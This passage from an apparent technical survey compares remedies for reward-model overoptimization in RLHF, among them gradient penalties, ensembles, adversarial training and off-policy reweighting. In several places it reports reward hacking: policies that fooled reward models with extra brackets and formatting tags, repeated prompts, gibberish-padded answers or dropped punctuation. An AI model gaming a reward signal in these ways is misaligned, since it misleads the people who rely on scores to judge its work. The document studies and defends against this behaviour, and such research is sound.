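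Flatness helps against ripples. In the example x² + sin(kπx)/k, the parabola contributes 1.3 to the average squared slope between −1 and 1, and the ripples contribute 4.9. With k = 100, a weak penalty on slope could smooth the ripples away and leave the parabola almost intact, which would extend the safe distance.

Average steepness is a poor guide to how much smoothing a model needs. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) measured how fast several image reward functions change as an untuned generator removes noise. For each function, the steepest change was 8 to 14 times the average. Tuning could move the generator into regions where the reward functions are even steeper.

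Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, come closest to testing an input-gradient penalty on a language reward model. They shift the token embeddings a short distance in the direction that increases the loss and train the model to still rank the answers correctly. A shift of length ε raises the loss by about ε times the length of the loss gradient, so this works much like penalizing the gradient.

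They then attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model with HotFlip, which uses embedding gradients to propose word swaps, until a rejected answer outscored the preferred one. The attack needed 94 edits on average against the ordinary model and 123 against the one trained on shifted embeddings, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. A third model, trained not to raise its score when HotFlip swaps a word, needed 258. Attacks using typos and shuffled words succeeded against this third model 74% of the time, compared with 89% for the model trained on shifted embeddings. For text, training on real edits therefore worked better than flattening the reward with shifted embeddings.

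Two other remedies penalize gradients of different quantities:

| Method | Gradient of | With respect to | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobolev training | Surrogate's score | Surrogate's input | True gradient |
| Input-gradient penalty | Surrogate's score | Surrogate's input | Zero |
| Gradient regularization of the policy | Average score of the policy's answers | Policy's parameters | Zero |
| Surrogate sharpness penalty | Average score on the training data | Surrogate's parameters | Zero |

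### Keeping the policy where scores change gradually

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model as it is and change how the policy trains against it. If J(θ) is the average score of a policy with parameters θ, the policy maximizes

J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖².

The penalty steers training toward flat maxima, where small changes in the parameters barely affect the average score. For a policy whose outputs vary continuously, Ackermann and colleagues prove that similar outputs are likely to get similar scores at such maxima. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar outputs, a large gap between their scores must be an error in the reward model. A policy that rarely produces such pairs therefore stays where the reward model is more accurate.

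They also give a lower bound on how much these mistakes raise the reward model's loss. Suppose some pairs of outputs are so alike that their true rewards differ by at most 0.5, but the reward model scores them more than 2 apart. Its average Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's outputs must then exceed the lowest achievable loss by at least 0.13 times the share of such pairs. The 0.13 comes from 2(σ(2) − σ(0.5))², where σ is the logistic function. The bound assumes that true reward changes gradually as outputs change, which is doubtful for text.

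The method needs the gradient of a squared gradient, which it estimates by computing ∇J at two nearby parameter settings. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, a negligible increase next to the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

The standard precaution is still a KL penalty on the policy's distance from the starting policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that many other ways of restraining the policy have appeared in research but were dropped from the next model in the same line of work. With reference resets, the developer periodically replaces the starting policy in the penalty with the current one. This resembles moving the centre of a trust region, but without a simulator to check each step.

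The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 policies of three sizes beat reference answers on a set of chatbot instructions, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method and stopped training early.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
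| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization had the highest win rate at every size, though only the 3-billion-parameter policy gained much over a KL penalty. Because of the early stopping, these results reflect the peak win rate rather than how long the policy could train before declining. When the researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with other reward models, gradient regularization helped most with the weaker ones, and resets did slightly better with the strongest. GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the training preferences, so the experiment did not test the effect of wrong labels.

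The effect was much larger in a test on school mathematics problems, where a small language model set the reward by comparing each answer with the correct one. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5% accuracy. Training without a penalty reduced this to 1.9%, while a KL penalty raised it to 55.5% and gradient regularization raised it to 67.8%. Policies trained without a penalty learned to fool this model with extra brackets and formatting tags, and the gradient grew as they learned.

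Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method might favour maxima that are flat but wrong. They did not observe this, but a reward model that gives every flattering answer the same bonus could have such a maximum.

### Making the surrogate less sensitive to its own parameters

In *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) penalize a surrogate's sharpness, defined as the largest change in its average prediction when its parameters move by up to a distance ρ. This is approximately ρ times the length of that average's gradient with respect to the parameters. If the true function corresponds to some nearby parameter setting, a surrogate with low sharpness should make similar predictions to it. But the measure averages over inputs, so a rise at one input can cancel a fall at another.

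A model can have low sharpness and still have large input slopes. For a linear surrogate ax + b, the gradient of the average prediction with respect to a and b is (average x, 1). This does not depend on a, so the sharpness penalty has no effect on the slope. In a neural network, the penalty can change the slopes, but only indirectly.

Dao and colleagues added the penalty to 11 optimization methods on four Design-Bench tasks. The score of the best of 128 designs improved in 35 of the 44 cases, by an average of 0.019, and fell in four. The largest gain, reported as 9.6%, was a rise of 0.096 in the benchmark's score for a policy-gradient method on D'Kitty. Ordinary penalties on the size of the surrogate's weights raised the score about half as much in that case.

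The penalty did not fix overoptimization on the Ant robot task. With it, plain gradient ascent improved from 0.303 to 0.320, still far below the 0.565 of the best design in the training data. Conservative objective models, which lower the predicted scores of designs the optimizer reaches, reached 0.897 without the penalty and 0.901 with it.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, usually from different random starting points. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. A developer can optimize the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three approximate the same formula,

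−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r runs over the models' scores and a smaller β means more caution. A very large β gives the average and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose four models score an answer 2 and a fifth scores it −1. The average is 1.4 and the variance is 1.8. With β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.43 and the variance version gives 0.5. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the variance version gives −7.6, far below the lowest of the five scores. The theory does not show which rule works best in practice.

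Averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes. If each of J models has error variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

s²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. Afrin and Shihab (2026) found in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that four real models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. But they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own errors can look like mistakes that all four models share, so the true figure may be higher.

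Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement among the models in an ensemble cannot reveal a mistake they all share. If every model overrates flattering answers by one point, their scores are the same as if those answers were really worth one point more. Finding the mistake requires information from outside the ensemble.

In their test, the models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Averaging the scores of five models picked a correct answer for 10% of problems, about 3 percentage points more than a single model did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain average. The policy that wrote the answers was very weak, so the benefit could be larger or smaller with a stronger one.

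Disagreement between reward models is most informative when it is large. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) compared the disagreement between two reward models with a gold model's scores. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers written to exploit one of the reward models. A disagreement penalty may therefore add noise early in training and become useful only as the policy moves away from the data.

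*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures uncertainty with a single reward model. It penalizes answers whose internal features are unusual compared with those of the starting policy's answers.

### Training on answers that fool the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues used that disagreement to build Adv-RM. They trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scored above average but a second scored very low. They then added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary answer was labeled better than one of these, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

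The attacks exposed crude mistakes in large, widely used reward models. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks had made these models prefer the worse answer.

With an Adv-RM reward model, a policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary one. In the gold-model experiment, however, the peak true reward rose only slightly, so the method mainly delays the decline. Because the delay was measured in training steps, it is also unclear how much of it came from slower learning. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224 but required no additional human labels.

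Tamber and colleagues combined several kinds of altered text with the shifts in embeddings. Policies trained against the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model beat those trained against an ordinary one in 46% of comparisons and lost 40% to 43%, depending on the KL penalty. They did slightly better while staying closer to the starting policy in KL distance.

Adv-RM cannot find a flaw that both of its reward models share. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train an auditor to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal representations. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others.

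### Reweighting the comparisons already collected

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, periodically retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, with more weight on answers that the current policy is likely to write. The weight for a pair of answers a and b is

π(a)π(b) / (π₀(a)π₀(b)),

where π is the current policy and π₀ the one that wrote the data. In theory, enough data weighted this way would produce the reward model that fits the current policy's answers best.

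The weights become extreme for long texts. If the current policy makes every token of two 100-token answers 10% more likely, the weight is about 190 million, and a few such pairs would dominate training. The researchers therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 190 million into 1.02, but weights this close to 1 barely change the training data.

Even so, the full method raised win rates on summarization, as judged by a gold model, from 62.9% to 73.6% for a 1-billion-parameter policy and from 80.5% to 89.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Most of the gain seems to come from a second change, measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original. In a separate run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Retraining the reward model as well brought it to 68.6%, and another round to 71.7%.

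### What slope labels would have to beat

The remedies deal with different causes of overoptimization:

| Remedy | Scarce labels | Missing labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | Smooths out noise | Limits how steeply scores rise | No |
| Gradient regularization of the policy | Avoids sharp, noisy peaks | Avoids sharp errors | No |
| Surrogate sharpness penalty | May reduce noise | Little effect on Ant | No |
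| Ensemble | Averages out noise | Helps if the models disagree | No |
| Adversarial training | Little | Adds labels where the attack succeeds | Not if both models share the bias |
| Off-policy correction | Can make noise worse | Uses the most relevant existing labels | No |

None of them reliably corrects a bias that annotators share, although an edit like HARVE's might if the developer already knows about it.

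Slope labels would combine most naturally with adversarial training. An attack shows which changes an optimizer will exploit, and annotators could then judge short edits in those directions instead of random ones. They could also label edits whose effects the members of an ensemble disagree about, but Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

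A developer could apply off-policy weights to slope labels as easily as to ordinary comparisons. Gradient regularization of the policy works with any reward model. An input-gradient penalty is harder to combine with slope labels because it pulls every slope toward zero, including those the labels show to be steep. A developer could restrict the penalty to directions that no label covers.

A fair comparison also has to count computing and people's time. Adv-RM takes 448 more GPU-hours than ordinary training. Collecting 10,000 human slope labels would take annotators about 1,160 hours at the 419 seconds per comparison that CH-Wang and colleagues measured. Pairs that differ by one edit should be quicker to judge, but skilled annotation usually costs far more per hour than a GPU. Slopes from a teacher model or a known invariance avoid most of that expense, so they could compete with adversarial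 training on computing alone.
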